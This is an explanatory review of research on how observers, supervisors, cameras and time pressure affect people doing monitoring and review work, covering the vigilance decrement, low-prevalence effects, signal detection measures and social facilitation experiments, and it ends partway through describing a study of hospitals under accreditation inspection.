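# How observers, visitors and time pressure affect people who monitor and oversee systems

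## Monitoring, review and how their accuracy is measured

Monitoring means watching a system, or what it produces, for signs of trouble. People who do this work include radar operators, air traffic controllers, nuclear plant operators, radiologists who screen for cancer, airport baggage screeners and, more recently, people who check the output of AI systems. Psychologists have studied monitoring since the Second World War, mostly by having a volunteer watch a dull display and counting what the volunteer misses. Outside the laboratory, people who monitor systems may also have a supervisor standing behind them, a camera recording the room, visitors touring it or a deadline to meet.

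It isn't obvious whether being watched makes people worse at monitoring, because an observer can draw their attention away from the display but can also keep them awake and trying. Some evidence suggests that observers help. Claypoole and Szalma (2017), in *Examining Social Facilitation In Vigilance*, found that false alarms and response times both fell on a watching task when a supervisory figure was present. Miyazaki (2015), in *Influence of being videotaped on the prevalence effect during visual search*, found fewer misses in a simulated baggage search when cameras were filming the searchers. It is harder to tell whether such monitors had become better at the job, because a person can catch more simply by raising the alarm more often.

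Vigilance papers often call the person at the display "the observer". This is confusing when someone else is watching that person, so it is better to call the person at the display the "monitor" and anyone watching them, in the room or through a camera, the "observer".

Oversight includes two different jobs, continuous watch and review with sign-off. A watchkeeper spends hours at a display on which almost nothing happens, waiting for a signal that may last a second or two and not come back. A reviewer receives a body of evidence, such as a drug company's trial data or the test results for a new AI model, has until a set date to examine it, and then approves or refuses. The reviewer can reread a page or ask for another analysis, but a watchkeeper can't look again at a signal that has faded. Accuracy is much easier to measure on a watch, partly because a watchkeeper makes hundreds of small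 decisions that a researcher can score, while a reviewer makes one large decision and may not learn for years whether it was right. Baggage screening combines features of both jobs, because screeners give a verdict on each bag but the bags keep coming for hours.

### The vigilance decrement

In 1943 the psychologist Norman Mackworth took on a problem for the Royal Air Force, whose airborne radar operators were missing the blips of German submarines on long patrols over the Bay of Biscay. According to the National Academies' *Vigilance and Target Detection*, the men had extensive training and strong reasons to try hard, but they missed more blips as the watch went on.

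Mackworth built a laboratory version of the job. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025) describes a line like a clock hand that moved round a plain white background in regular steps. Now and then it made a double jump, which the volunteer had to report. A session lasted two hours. Gizmodo's *How One Man Beat The Mackworth Clock* puts the rate at about 12 double jumps per half-hour. At one step a second, that is about 0.7% of the 1,800 movements.

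Detection accuracy dropped by about 10 percent in the first half-hour and then went on falling more slowly. Researchers have reproduced this many times since and call it the vigilance decrement. The National Academies chapter cites a review of many such tasks in which the decline was complete 20 to 35 minutes into the watch, and at least half of it occurred in the first 15 minutes. On especially demanding tasks, the decrement can appear within the first few minutes.

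Mackworth also looked for ways to prevent the vigilance decrement. A telephone call in the middle of the session, a half-hour break, and telling people how they were doing each reduced or removed it, but urging them to pay special attention had no effect (Klein and Feltmate, 2025, *The vigilance decrement*). The telephone call result shows that interruptions don't always hurt performance. However, the clock test gives a monitor nothing to lose track of, so the result may not apply to someone who is halfway through a calculation when the phone rings.

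### Rare targets

People also miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, even if they aren't tired. This is called the low-prevalence effect, where prevalence is the share of items that contain a target. In the founding experiment, by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, volunteers missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one and 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. Targets can be even rarer in real searches. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* puts the incidence of breast cancer in Australia at about 115 per 100,000, and notes that trained radiologists and airport security officers also show the effect.

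The leading explanation is that searchers who rarely find anything come to want more evidence before they call something a target and also give up on each image sooner.

The low-prevalence effect, in which searchers miss more targets when targets are rare, has been hard to reduce. Wolfe's group tried seven changes to the task, including forcing people to respond more slowly and having two searchers work together. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, the only change that improved detection of rare targets was adding occasional bursts in which targets were common and searchers learned after each image whether they had been right. The bursts also raised false alarms. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, reduced the effect by scattering trials with known targets through the search,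 again with feedback. Eye tracking suggested that the probes guided people's gaze towards the right features without changing how willing they were to say "target". The probes mostly helped people find the kind of target used in the probes, which limits their value in searches for unanticipated threats.

### Sensitivity and criterion

Signal detection theory defines willingness to say "target", and *Beyond detection rate* (Skinner and Giesbrecht, 2025) gives a short primer. Suppose that a monitor looks at each item and gets some amount of evidence that it is a signal. For example, a shape in an X-ray might look a bit like a knife, or a lot like one. Bags with knives produce more evidence on average than bags without, but the two bell curves of evidence overlap. The monitor therefore has to choose a cut-off, and says "signal" whenever the evidence exceeds it. A real signal above the cut-off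 is a hit, and one below it is a miss. A harmless item above the cut-off is a false alarm, and one below it is a correct rejection.

Sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d prime", is the distance between the centres of the two curves in standard deviations. The criterion, c, is the position of the cut-off, counted from the midpoint between the curves. If the curves have the same width, both follow from two percentages:

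d′ = z(hits) − z(false alarms)

c = −½[z(hits) + z(false alarms)]

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. A d′ of zero means the monitor is guessing. A positive c means the monitor requires more evidence before raising an alarm than a neutral monitor does, and so misses more and raises fewer false alarms.

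A hypothetical screener catches 80% of the knives and stops 10% of the harmless bags. Then z(hits) is 0.84 and z(false alarms) is −1.28, which gives a d′ of about 2.12 and a c of about 0.22. When a supervisor walks in, the screener becomes more willing to stop a bag. The table shows the effect of this change, and what would happen if the screener had instead become better at telling knives from umbrellas and kept the same cut-off.

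| Invented screener | Hits | False alarms | d′ | c |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alone | 80% | 10% | 2.12 | 0.22 |
| Readier to stop a bag | about 90% | about 20% | 2.12 | −0.20 |
| Better at telling them apart | about 86% | about 6% | 2.60 | 0.22 |

Judged by hits alone, the middle row looks best, but the screener there catches more knives without seeing any better. The number of extra false alarms for each extra knife caught depends on how rare knives are. In 1,000 bags with 10 knives, a screener who changes criterion catches nine knives instead of eight, and stops more than 190 harmless bags instead of 99. The extra false alarms may be well worth accepting if the target is a bomb or a tumour, but somebody has to check them.

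The same caution applies to the effect of the supervisor in Claypoole and Szalma's study. Fewer false alarms could mean that participants got better at telling signals from non-signals, or only that they needed stronger evidence before reporting one. Distinguishing these explanations requires both the hit rate and the false alarm rate.

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people's criterion for reporting one became stricter by 1.8 standard deviations, a very large shift for psychology, while their sensitivity did not reliably change. The 1.8 is probably too high, since smaller studies reported bigger shifts and data were unavailable for more than half of the eligible comparisons. The direction is more certain, because the 95% prediction interval for future results runs from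 almost no shift to a very large one, all towards strictness.

Feedback has mixed effects. On Mackworth's clock, it held off the decrement. In searches for rare targets, Caruso and colleagues found that telling people after every item whether they were right was associated with a larger shift towards strictness, presumably because they learn that "nothing there" is usually the correct answer. Many monitors outside the laboratory get no immediate feedback, so studies that supply it may exaggerate this shift.

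Researchers have argued longer over the vigilance decrement. In 1963, Donald Broadbent and Margaret Gregory found that monitors became stricter about reporting signals over time but lost no sensitivity, while Jane Mackworth and M. M. Taylor found that sensitivity fell. Raja Parasuraman later proposed that sensitivity drops only when events come quickly and the monitor has to compare each one with a standard held in memory. In a 1995 meta-analysis of 138 experimental conditions, See and colleagues found that sensitivity fell across a much wider range of tasks.

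Losses of sensitivity are hard to measure, partly because most monitors raise hardly any false alarms, and a rate already near zero has almost no room to fall. Suppose that a monitor sees 100 harmless items in each half of a session and never raises a false alarm. Because z(0) is infinite, researchers commonly substitute half an error, here 0.5%. If hits fall from 80% to 60%, the computed d′ falls from about 3.4 to 2.8. Yet a monitor with a steady d′ of 3.5 who had only become more reluctant to report signals would usually produce the same record. Lapses of attention add to the problem, since someone who is daydreaming reports no signals and raises no false alarms. Klein and Feltmate conclude that some reported losses of sensitivity are artefacts of this sort, but that it would be wrong to dismiss all of them. The finding that monitors adopt a stricter criterion is more dependable.

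Another explanation for the vigilance decrement is that signals are rarer than monitors expect. Monitors report too many signals at the start of a session, then reduce their reports towards the true rate, and their correct detections fall along with their false alarms. An analysis of 30 published studies supported the view that this adjustment is a major reason monitors become stricter about what they report.

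Nobody can compute d′ from a single decision to approve a drug or release a model, but the distinction between sensitivity and criterion still applies to the reviewer. A reviewer who overlooks a damning result has failed to tell signal from noise, while one who sees it and decides it doesn't justify refusal has applied a criterion. Pressure could affect either the ability to recognize such a result or the threshold for refusing.

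### Who is present, and what kind of hurry

"Being watched" covers several situations with little in common:

- An evaluator will judge the work, or the monitor believes so. A camera counts if the monitor thinks that someone will look at the recording.
- A passive onlooker is in the room and neither judges, helps nor does the task. Psychologists call this mere presence.
- A co-worker does the same task alongside the monitor, and may catch what the monitor misses or give the monitor a reason to relax.
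- A visitor is an outsider or a senior guest with no part in the task, who may nevertheless ask questions, block a sightline or need looking after.
- A superior can give orders, change the schedule and affect the monitor's career after the shift is over.

One person can fill several of these roles. An admiral who drops in on a control room is both a visitor and a superior, and the crew will probably think he is evaluating them too. We can't assume that results from experiments with a silent stranger in the room also apply to him.

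People tested alone may still feel that they are being evaluated. In 1952 the psychologist Brian Shackel took the clock test on consecutive nights without sleep and was the only participant who got no worse. He explained years later that he had been pacing the room and counting the clicks so that he could tell when the hand had gained a space. Gizmodo quotes his view that all subjects think they are being personally evaluated and will look for any way to do their best. If he was right, an experiment on observers compares stronger evaluation with weaker evaluation, and may understate the effect of being evaluated at all.

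Time pressure also takes different forms. A person is under time pressure when they have less time than they would take to do the task to their usual standard, so a six-second limit puts no pressure on a screener who needs three seconds. At a scanner, the limit is a matter of seconds per item, and working faster generally reduces accuracy. On a watch, the rate at which events arrive has a similar effect. The National Academies chapter reports that faster streams of harmless events make detection slower and less accurate, even when the proportion of signals stays the same. Caruso and colleagues found that time limits per item did not reliably change the size of the low-prevalence shift, but they note that experiments with tight limits often use easier displays.

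A deadline for a whole task lets the person decide how to divide the time. A reviewer with three weeks for a six-week job can read everything quickly, or read half carefully and skim the rest, and will miss different things with each approach.

An organisation's schedule, such as a sailing time, a statutory date or a product launch, also creates pressure, but the individual may never experience it as time pressure. A launch date puts little time pressure on a reviewer who was going to finish a week early, but a great deal on one who received the test results the night before.

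## Why being watched changes performance

Since the 1890s, psychologists have compared how people perform alone and with others present, often with conflicting results. In 1898 Norman Triplett reported that children wound a fishing reel faster when they raced another child. McHugh and colleagues repeated his experiment in 2025 with more than 400 children and got the same result, according to Vaughan, Grady and colleagues, in *Social Facilitation*. Other researchers found that an audience could make people perform worse, for example when memorising nonsense syllables. The field took the name "social facilitation" in the 1920s, and psychologists now use it for harmful effects as well as helpful ones. Seitchik, Brown and Harkins (2015), in *Social Facilitation*, review a century of explanations and conclude that researchers are no closer to finding the cause than they were at the start.

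The explanations lead to different expectations about people who monitor systems. Suppose that an operator at a chemical plant checks a row of gauges every few minutes. The usual fault is a needle in the red zone, which the operator has reported hundreds of times. One night, while a supervisor is standing behind the operator's chair, every needle is in its normal range, but the flow gauge shows liquid moving through a pipe whose pump is off. The operator can only notice this fault by comparing two gauges that each look normal.

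### Drive and evaluation apprehension

In 1965 Robert Zajonc proposed that the presence of other people raises arousal, or "drive", which strengthens a person's dominant response, the one they are already most likely to make. After enough practice the dominant response is usually correct, so having others present helps. When someone is still learning or meets an unusual case, the dominant response is often wrong, and having others present makes them more likely to give it.

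The operator's dominant response to a needle in the red is to report it. Drive theory implies that the operator will report more of these faults, and sooner, when the supervisor is there. It also implies that the operator will be more likely to pass over the flow gauge, because the dominant response to a needle in its normal range is to move on.

Zajonc thought another person's mere presence was enough to affect performance. Nickolas Cottrell argued instead that people learn to associate audiences with praise and blame, and that drive rises because they anticipate either, a theory known as evaluation apprehension. *Social Facilitation of Dominant Responses by the Presence of an Audience* (Cottrell, Sekerak and colleagues, 1968) tested whether presence alone was enough. The researchers taught 45 students ten nonsense words, having them read some aloud only once and others up to 25 times. The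 students then had to name words that flashed on a screen. On most trials the flash was a reversed word shown for a hundredth of a second, too briefly to read, so the students were guessing, and their guesses showed which words came to mind first. Fifteen students did this alone, fifteen in front of two spectators, and fifteen in a room with two blindfolded people who were supposedly adjusting their eyes to the dark for another experiment.

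Students in all three groups guessed the more practised words more often. On the fitted lines, students who were alone named the two most practised words about 6 more times in every 30 guesses than the two least practised. The difference was about 7 with blindfolded company, which isn't reliably larger, and about 12 with spectators. When the experimenter showed words for long enough to read, the three groups were about equally accurate. So spectators changed which words students favoured when they had no evidence, but there was no sign that they changed how well students read the words. If monitors react in the same way, being observed would mainly shift their criterion.

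Other experimenters have found that another person's presence affects performance even when evaluation is unlikely. In Platania and Moran's *Social Facilitation as a Function of the Mere Presence of Others* (2001), students who judged the sizes of squares gave their favourite numbers more often when another person was there. Such results are hard to weigh because few experiments include people who are truly alone. Bernard Guerin judged that only 18 of 313 studies tested mere presence properly, and 11 of those found an effect. Seitchik and colleagues consider even his criteria too loose, because participants in most of the 18 could expect the experimenter to look at their results afterwards. They still conclude that mere presence has some effect and that evaluation probably adds to it.

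Zajonc also tested cockroaches, which presumably don't worry about being judged. The presence of other cockroaches helped them on a straight runway but hindered them in a maze. However, Vaughan and colleagues note that when Halfmann, Bredehöft and Häusser repeated the experiment in 2020, the cockroaches were slower on both tasks when others were present.

### Distraction-conflict

According to Robert Baron's distraction-conflict theory, people working around others are tempted to attend to them as well as to the task, and this conflict can overload them. They then narrow their attention to whatever is most central to the task, or to the middle of the display. Narrower attention improves performance when the task depends on a few cues, because people ignore irrelevant material, but harms it when the task depends on many.

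Narrowed attention would help the operator spot a red needle on a main gauge. It would make a red needle at the edge of the panel easier to miss and the flow problem harder to see, because spotting that problem takes two readings. Under Zajonc's theory, the operator also misses the flow problem, but the reason is that the habit of thinking "normal, move on" is so strong.

*Influence of Coactors on Saccadic and Manual Responses* (Oliva, Niehorster and colleagues, 2017) used eye movements to compare the two theories. People automatically look at a dot that appears at the edge of a screen, and must suppress that movement to look the other way. If the presence of others strengthens dominant responses, as drive theory holds, it should speed up the automatic glance and slow the controlled one. People doing the task side by side in groups of two to eight made slower controlled glances than people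 tested alone, but their automatic glances were no faster. This fits competition for attention better than drive, although each condition had only 20 people, and the study tested people working alongside others, not in front of an audience.

### Mere effort

In Stephen Harkins's mere effort theory, people who expect to be evaluated try harder because they want to do well. This extra effort first strengthens the dominant response, much as drive does. But if people notice that this response is wrong, know the right one and still have time to give it, they correct themselves faster than people who care less.

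Harkins and his colleagues tested how expecting to be evaluated affects performance on the Stroop task. People see a colour word in ink of another colour, such as "red" in green ink, and have to name the ink colour. Reading the word is the dominant response, so this takes longer than naming the colour of a row of green crosses, a delay called Stroop interference. People who expected evaluation did worse than those who didn't when the time limit was one second or less, but better when it was two seconds. Drive theory can't explain the improvement, because it predicts that evaluation strengthens the urge to read the word however much time there is. Narrowed attention should make the word easier to ignore at any speed, so it can't explain why people did worse under the shorter limits.

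The team also tracked people's eyes while they tried to look away from a flash. Those who expected to be evaluated looked toward the flash more often, but they recovered faster and still identified the target sooner.

Harkins gave people sets of three words and asked for a fourth related to all of them. For "lapse", "elephant" and "vivid", the answer is "memory". People who expected to be evaluated solved more of the easy sets and fewer of the hard ones. Harkins argues that they came up with more of the obvious associations, which solve the easy sets but suppress the remote associations that the hard sets require.

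On this theory, supervision makes the operator more inclined to move on from the flow gauge. An operator who has seen such a reading in training and has half a minute to think should catch it sooner than they would alone. One who has to clear the panel in seconds, or doesn't know that the combination means trouble, is more likely to miss it.

Much of the support for mere effort comes from Harkins's own group, and some results don't fit the theory. Augustinova and Ferrand found that the presence of others reduced interference from colour words but didn't speed up responses to neutral items, which extra effort should also do. In other experiments, a misleading flash just before a target had less effect on people who were being evaluated, which suggests that they were filtering it out. Seitchik and colleagues reply that those experiments recorded only reaction times, so people may have looked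 at the flash and recovered quickly.

### Choking under pressure

Psychologists call it choking when people perform worse under pressure than expected for their skill. There are two main explanations. Worry may use up working memory, the small store that holds what people are thinking about. Or pressure may disrupt a skill by making people pay attention to steps they normally perform automatically. In a baseball simulator, for example, expert batters hit worse under pressure but got better at reporting which way the bat was moving.

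DeCaro, Thomas and colleagues (2011) proposed in *Choking Under Pressure* that pressure over the outcome, such as a bonus for a good score, makes people worry, while being watched makes them attend to what they are doing. Students in their study learned to sort coloured shapes into two categories. In one version a simple rule worked, such as putting red shapes in one category and green in the other, and people find rules like this by testing ideas in working memory. In the other version the right category depended on three features at once, in a way that is very hard to put into words, so people had to get a feel for it. Pressure over the outcome hurt learning in the simple-rule version. Being watched hurt learning in the other version, and also hurt performance on a reaction-time task that people do largely without conscious control.

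For the operator, this implies the opposite of what drive theory predicts. Scanning the gauges is the practised skill, so the supervisor's presence should disrupt it and make the operator more likely to miss familiar faults. Working out why liquid is flowing past an idle pump takes explicit reasoning, which suffers when the operator is worrying about a bonus or a reprimand. A supervisor who decides on promotions brings both kinds of pressure. However, the students were learning new categories, while the operator has years of practice, so the comparison is loose.

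### Where the predictions differ

The theorists mostly didn't write about hits and false alarms, so the entries below are inferences from their theories. Each entry compares an operator who is being watched with the same operator working alone.

| Explanation | Red needle | Flow with the pump off | False alarms | Speed of the sweep |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Drive | More hits | More misses | Fewer | Faster |
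| Evaluation apprehension | More hits, if the observer may judge | More misses, if the observer may judge | Fewer | Faster |
| Distraction-conflict | More hits on central gauges, fewer at the edges | More misses | Fewer | Faster on central gauges |
| Mere effort | More hits | More hits with time and knowledge, otherwise more misses | Fewer, given time to check | Faster |
| Choking from being watched | More misses | Little change | More | Slower |

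Claypoole and Szalma found fewer false alarms and faster responses when a supervisory figure was present, which is compatible with every row of the table except the last. Other comparisons would tell researchers more. If fear of judgement is the cause, a visitor who can't see the panel should have no effect. If the mere effort explanation is right, an observer who harms performance should improve it once the operator has more time. An experienced operator should get worse at spotting a red needle in the middle of the panel when watched only if choking is the explanation.

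### How large the effects are

The largest general review, *Social facilitation* (Bond and Titus, 1983), combined 241 studies with nearly 24,000 participants. The presence of others made people faster and slightly more accurate at simple tasks, but slower and less accurate at complex ones. The gain in accuracy at simple tasks could disappear if unpublished null results were included. The effects were small. In a typical experiment, the presence of others accounted for between 0.3% and 3% of the variation in performance, which is a difference of roughly 0.1 to 0.35 standard deviations between two groups of equal size.

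The review's findings fit poorly with two of the theories. The presence of others raised physiological arousal only during complex tasks, whereas Zajonc's theory predicts a rise during simple ones too. The effects were also unrelated to how much reason people had to fear evaluation. Seitchik and colleagues attribute this to the experiments, which varied haphazardly in what participants believed about who would see their results. In 96 of the 241 studies, the experimenter was in the room with the person who was supposedly alone.

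*Meta-Analysis of Social Presence Effects on Stroop Task Performance* (Garcia-Marques and Fernandes, 2024) combined 33 studies of the Stroop task with 1,766 participants. People showed less interference in company, by 0.30 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.17 to 0.44). Company helped them override a habit more quickly, as measured by reaction times, but did not increase the number of correct responses. For someone who is monitoring a system and has plenty of time, being right matters more than saving a fraction of a second.

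The effect was stronger when the other people were paying attention to the participant, but this difference came mostly from experiments in which they were competing or cooperating. Observers who were explicitly there to evaluate had no reliable effect. This is evidence against both the evaluation apprehension and mere effort explanations, although there were few studies of each type among the 33. The benefit also shrank as the number of trials increased, which is a reason to expect little of it late in a long watch. Garcia-Marques and Fernandes included only experiments that reported interference in reaction times, so their average doesn't show whether observers cause more errors under tight time limits.

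### Whether monitoring is a simple task

The averages in Bond and Titus are fairly described by the usual summary of this research, that company improves performance on simple tasks and harms it on hard ones. This summary is difficult to apply to monitoring because drive theory calls a task simple if the dominant response is correct, however easy or difficult the task feels. Zajonc's *Social enhancement and impairment of performance in the cockroach* explains that company strengthens dominant responses whatever they are, so a critical test requires knowing beforehand which response is dominant. Otherwise a researcher can call a task simple because performance improved, or complex because it declined.

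On Mackworth's clock, ordinary steps far outnumbered double jumps. If the monitor's dominant response is to do nothing, it is correct nearly all the time, so the task counts as simple. But that response is wrong for double jumps, the only movements the monitor has to report. Company would then produce fewer false alarms and more misses, as if the monitor had adopted a stricter criterion. Alternatively, the dominant response to a double jump could be to report it, and company should then produce more hits. Drive theory fits both results unless someone has first measured which response is dominant.

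Small changes to a task can also reverse the effect. In *Peer Presence Effects on Eye Movements and Attentional Performance* (Tricoche, Ferrand-Verdejo and colleagues, 2020), people looked towards a target or away from it, either alone or with a friend in the room who couldn't see how they were doing. The friend's presence made both kinds of movement faster when they came in separate blocks, but slower when they were mixed together. The researchers had expected company to help with the easy movement and hinder the hard one within the same session, but it didn't. They also found no significant effect on visual search or on a 13-minute test of sustained attention. In the Stroop studies, by contrast, company helped more when easy and conflicting words were mixed in an unpredictable order. Mixing makes both tasks harder, so difficulty alone can't explain why company hurt in one case and helped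 in the other.

Difficulty also depends on the person and the moment. A trainee has difficulty with a panel that a veteran finds simple, and even the veteran's task becomes difficult when the pump is off but the liquid keeps flowing. An employer who wants to predict whether an observer will help could more easily find out how long the person monitoring the system has to correct a first impression than how difficult the task will be.

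## What observers do to monitoring in experiments and in the field

Most experiments on the effects of other people's presence have used puzzles, word tasks or quick-reaction tasks, and few have used long monitoring tasks. Claypoole and Szalma noted in 2017 that vigilance researchers had rarely studied the presence of others, and later ran several experiments on it at the University of Central Florida. Other researchers have tested the effects of visiting officers and video cameras. Outside the laboratory, the best evidence comes from hospitals during inspections and from workplaces where software records what employees do.

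### Observers on a watch

Claypoole and Szalma expected a supervisor's presence to improve performance, but thought it might also increase monitors' workload and stress. Monitors made fewer false alarms and responded faster when a supervisory figure was present. The researchers concluded that an observer can help or harm monitoring, depending on who the observer is and which measure of performance is used.

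In *Facilitating Sustained Attention*, Claypoole and Szalma (2018) separated the effect of a supervisor's presence from the effect of being evaluated. They gave 132 people a 24-minute monitoring task of the "cognitive" type, in which signals differ from other events in meaning, such as numerical value, rather than in brightness or loudness. Participants raised a smaller proportion of false alarms in the presence of an evaluator than when alone. The presence of someone who didn't evaluate them made no significant difference. Claypoole and Szalma suggest that another person's presence may improve detection during monitoring only if it involves evaluation.

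The experiment is weak evidence that mere presence has no effect, though it is better evidence that evaluation helps. If the researchers divided participants equally between the three conditions, each condition had 44 people. A comparison of two groups that size will usually detect a difference of 0.6 standard deviations, but the effects of other people's presence in Bond and Titus's review were roughly 0.1 to 0.35. Even an effect of 0.35 would reach statistical significance only about four times in ten.

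Claypoole and Szalma's (2018) experiment with co-workers, *Independent Coactors May Improve Performance And Lower Workload*, also makes it harder to say that evaluation is necessary. In it, 100 people did a 24-minute watch either alone or beside a co-worker who did the same task independently and was secretly working for the researchers. Participants with a co-worker raised fewer false alarms and rated their workload as lower, although the researchers had predicted that it would go up. Their stress was no different. The co-worker had no authority to judge anyone. Participants may still have compared themselves with the co-worker, which would be a kind of evaluation, or they may just have found the task less dull with company.

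Claypoole, Neigel and colleagues (2019) again favoured evaluative presence in *Evaluative social presence can improve vigilance performance*, but stressed that keeping watch remains hard and stressful. In a smaller experiment, Claypoole and colleagues found that more extraverted participants detected fewer signals. With only 39 people spread over three conditions, the experiment was too small to show whether extraverts also respond differently to an observer. All of these results come from one group of researchers using similar tasks, so a replication by another group would add more than another experiment in the series.

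### Visits from a colonel

A much older experiment used a longer watch and a more intimidating observer. In *Vigilance Performance as a Function of Task and Environmental Variables*, Bergum and Lehr (1963) report 14 experiments they ran for the US Army at Fort Bliss, Texas, with National Guard trainees who were new to the task. Each trainee sat in a soundproof booth facing a ring of 20 red lamps. The lamps lit up in turn, like a single light moving round the ring, and the trainee had to press a button whenever a lamp failed to light. In the experiment on supervision, this happened 12 times an hour for 135 minutes.

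The researchers told the supervised trainees that a lieutenant colonel or a master sergeant would visit them from time to time. Each trainee had about four visits. The visitor stayed until at least one signal had occurred, pointed it out if the trainee missed it, and otherwise said little.

Supervised trainees made about 36% as many errors as unsupervised ones. Both groups got worse after the first part of the watch, but the supervised group performed better throughout. Supervision clearly improved overall performance, but the evidence that it slowed the decline was not statistically reliable. The colonel and the sergeant had similar effects, though each visited only ten trainees.

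The groups differed in more than rank. The researchers told unsupervised trainees to make themselves comfortable and do anything they liked that wouldn't interfere with the task, which may have encouraged them to slack off. Supervised trainees also got corrections, but these alone probably don't account for the gap. In another of the 14 experiments, a light showed trainees after every signal whether they had caught it, and they did not do significantly better than trainees without the light. Trainees who earned 20 cents for each signal they caught and lost 20 cents for each miss did better for the first 20 minutes and then no better than anyone else, whereas the officers' effect lasted more than two hours.

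The size of this effect is uncertain for two reasons. The description gives 20 trainees in each group, but the statistical table is consistent with a total of 30 trainees. Bergum and Lehr also report detections but not false alarms, so the supervised trainees may have noticed more signals or may just have pressed the button more readily.

A companion of equal rank had less effect at Fort Bliss. In three comparisons, trainees who shared a booth but worked independently did not detect significantly more signals than trainees who worked alone. But partners tended to have similar scores, with correlations of 0.71 and 0.77 in the two experiments that measured this. So the benefit of a co-worker may depend on who the co-worker is. Claypoole and Szalma's participants sat next to someone whose behaviour the researchers controlled, and colleagues on a real shift might be less helpful.

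### Cameras during a baggage search

Miyazaki tested the effect of observation from a distance. He had 100 students, three of whom he later excluded, look for a tool among pictures of toys, fruit, clothing and birds. Black dots were scattered over the picture to make the search harder. Each display held six objects and stayed on the screen until the student pressed "present" or "absent", or for ten seconds at most. The screen then showed whether the answer was right.

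Every student did the search twice. In one session, they had a camera in front of them and another behind, and the experimenter told them that a stranger would analyse the recording. In the other session, they worked alone without cameras. Half the students started with the cameras. Each session had 500 displays with a tool in 2% of them, 100 with a tool in 10% and 100 with a tool in half, and students got a message about which kind was coming.

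| Displays with a tool | Cameras | Misses per 1,000 tools | False alarms per 1,000 harmless displays | d′ | c |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2% | No | 334 | 1.3 | 3.45 | 1.24 |
| 2% | Yes | 307 | 2.2 | 3.54 | 1.19 |
| 10% | No | 190 | 3.7 | 3.40 | 0.76 |
| 10% | Yes | 165 | 4.5 | 3.49 | 0.70 |
| 50% | No | 63 | 27.3 | 3.63 | 0.19 |
| 50% | Yes | 60 | 24.3 | 3.71 | 0.17 |

When tools were rare, students on camera missed 27 fewer per 1,000 than students who were not. Each student was shown only ten rare tools in a session, so the cameras led to about one extra find for every four students. Without cameras, students missed 271 fewer tools per 1,000 when half of the displays contained one than when 2% did, which is ten times the effect of the cameras. The cameras' effect on misses was only just significant (p = 0.047), even with all three levels of prevalence combined.

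A gain this small could still be worth having, because the drawbacks were small. At a checkpoint where 2% of bags contained a target, 50,000 bags would include 1,000 targets. On these figures, cameras would help screeners find 27 more of them but add about 44 false alarms, and the increase in false alarms may be due to chance. Students on camera also weren't reliably slower.

Miyazaki attributes the fall in misses to a shift in the students' criterion towards saying "present". That shift was significant (p = 0.035), while the change in sensitivity (d′) fell short of significance (p = 0.068). But the two p-values are close, and d′ was higher with the cameras at all three levels of prevalence, by 0.08 or 0.09. The students may well have become slightly better at finding tools as well as slightly readier to report them.

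He also takes the result as support for the mere effort account, since a stronger dominant response would have made students press "absent" more often when tools were rare. This interpretation depends on students believing that someone would judge the recording, and he didn't check whether they did.

### Fewer false alarms or fewer misses

Claypoole and Szalma's participants raised fewer false alarms under observation, while Miyazaki's missed fewer targets and raised about as many false alarms as before. The two groups may have shifted their criterion in opposite directions, since Miyazaki's students became slightly more willing to report a target and Claypoole and Szalma's participants may have become more cautious.

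Suppose a monitor working alone catches 80% of signals and raises false alarms on 4% of other events, which gives a sensitivity (d′) of about 2.6. When a supervisor arrives, false alarms halve to 2%. If the monitor still catches 80% of signals, d′ has risen to about 2.9, and the monitor is better at telling signals from other events. If the monitor now catches only about 70%, d′ hasn't changed, and the supervisor has only made the monitor more cautious. On a radar watch, the extra missed signals would matter more than the avoided false alarms. Claypoole and Szalma call the fall in false alarms an improvement, which is right as long as detections didn't also fall.

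The results differ partly because the tasks left different amounts of room for improvement. In the 2% condition without cameras, Miyazaki's students averaged less than one false alarm in 490 harmless displays, so cameras could hardly reduce false alarms further. But the students missed a third of the tools, which left much more room to reduce misses.

A second possible reason is that people make fewer of the errors that others will notice. On a typical watch, a monitor presses a key for a signal and otherwise does nothing. An observer can see and hear a key press, so a monitor who isn't sure may hold back. A miss looks the same as a correct rejection unless the observer knows whether there was a signal. In Miyazaki's search, students had to press a button either way, and the word "Wrong" came up after every miss. They therefore knew when they had missed a tool and could expect whoever watched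 the recording to know it too. At Fort Bliss, officers pointed out misses in person, and detections rose.

This explanation fits all three sets of results, but it was proposed after they were known. A direct test would keep the task the same and show false alarms on one observer's screen and misses on another's. If the explanation is right, monitors should raise fewer alarms with the first observer and more with the second. A supervisor who complains about false alarms would also get fewer of them, but monitors may then detect fewer real events.

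Observers sometimes affect only speed. In *Gender composition mediates social facilitation effect in co-action condition*, people searched displays and did arithmetic faster, but no more accurately, beside someone doing the same task. Faster searching helps at a checkpoint with a queue, but much less on a watch where the monitor is waiting for something to happen.

These experiments give little support to the claim that onlookers generally degrade monitoring. An observer who judges the work can reduce at least one kind of error on a simple task, but there is no firm evidence that sensitivity improves by much. The experiments are weaker evidence about what happens on the job. Miyazaki's searchers were students with an average age of 19, and the Fort Bliss trainees were new to their task, so neither group had a professional's habits or boredom. Twenty-four minutes is long enough for most of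 the vigilance decrement to appear, but it is a small part of a shift.

The observers were also unusually unobtrusive. A camera doesn't interrupt with questions. The colonel and the sergeant did speak, but they went into the booth only when no signal was due, so they didn't distract trainees from one. Real visitors can come in at any time.

### Hospitals during inspection weeks

The Joint Commission accredits hospitals in the United States through unannounced on-site inspections. *Patient Mortality During Unannounced Accreditation Surveys at US Hospitals* (Barnett, Olenski and Jena, 2017) compared patients admitted during an inspection with patients admitted to the same hospitals in the three weeks before or after. It used records of admissions to 1,984 hospitals between 2008 and 2012 under Medicare, the federal insurance scheme mainly for older people. Because hospitals couldn't choose the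 week of the inspection, the two groups of patients should have been equally ill, and their recorded characteristics were similar.

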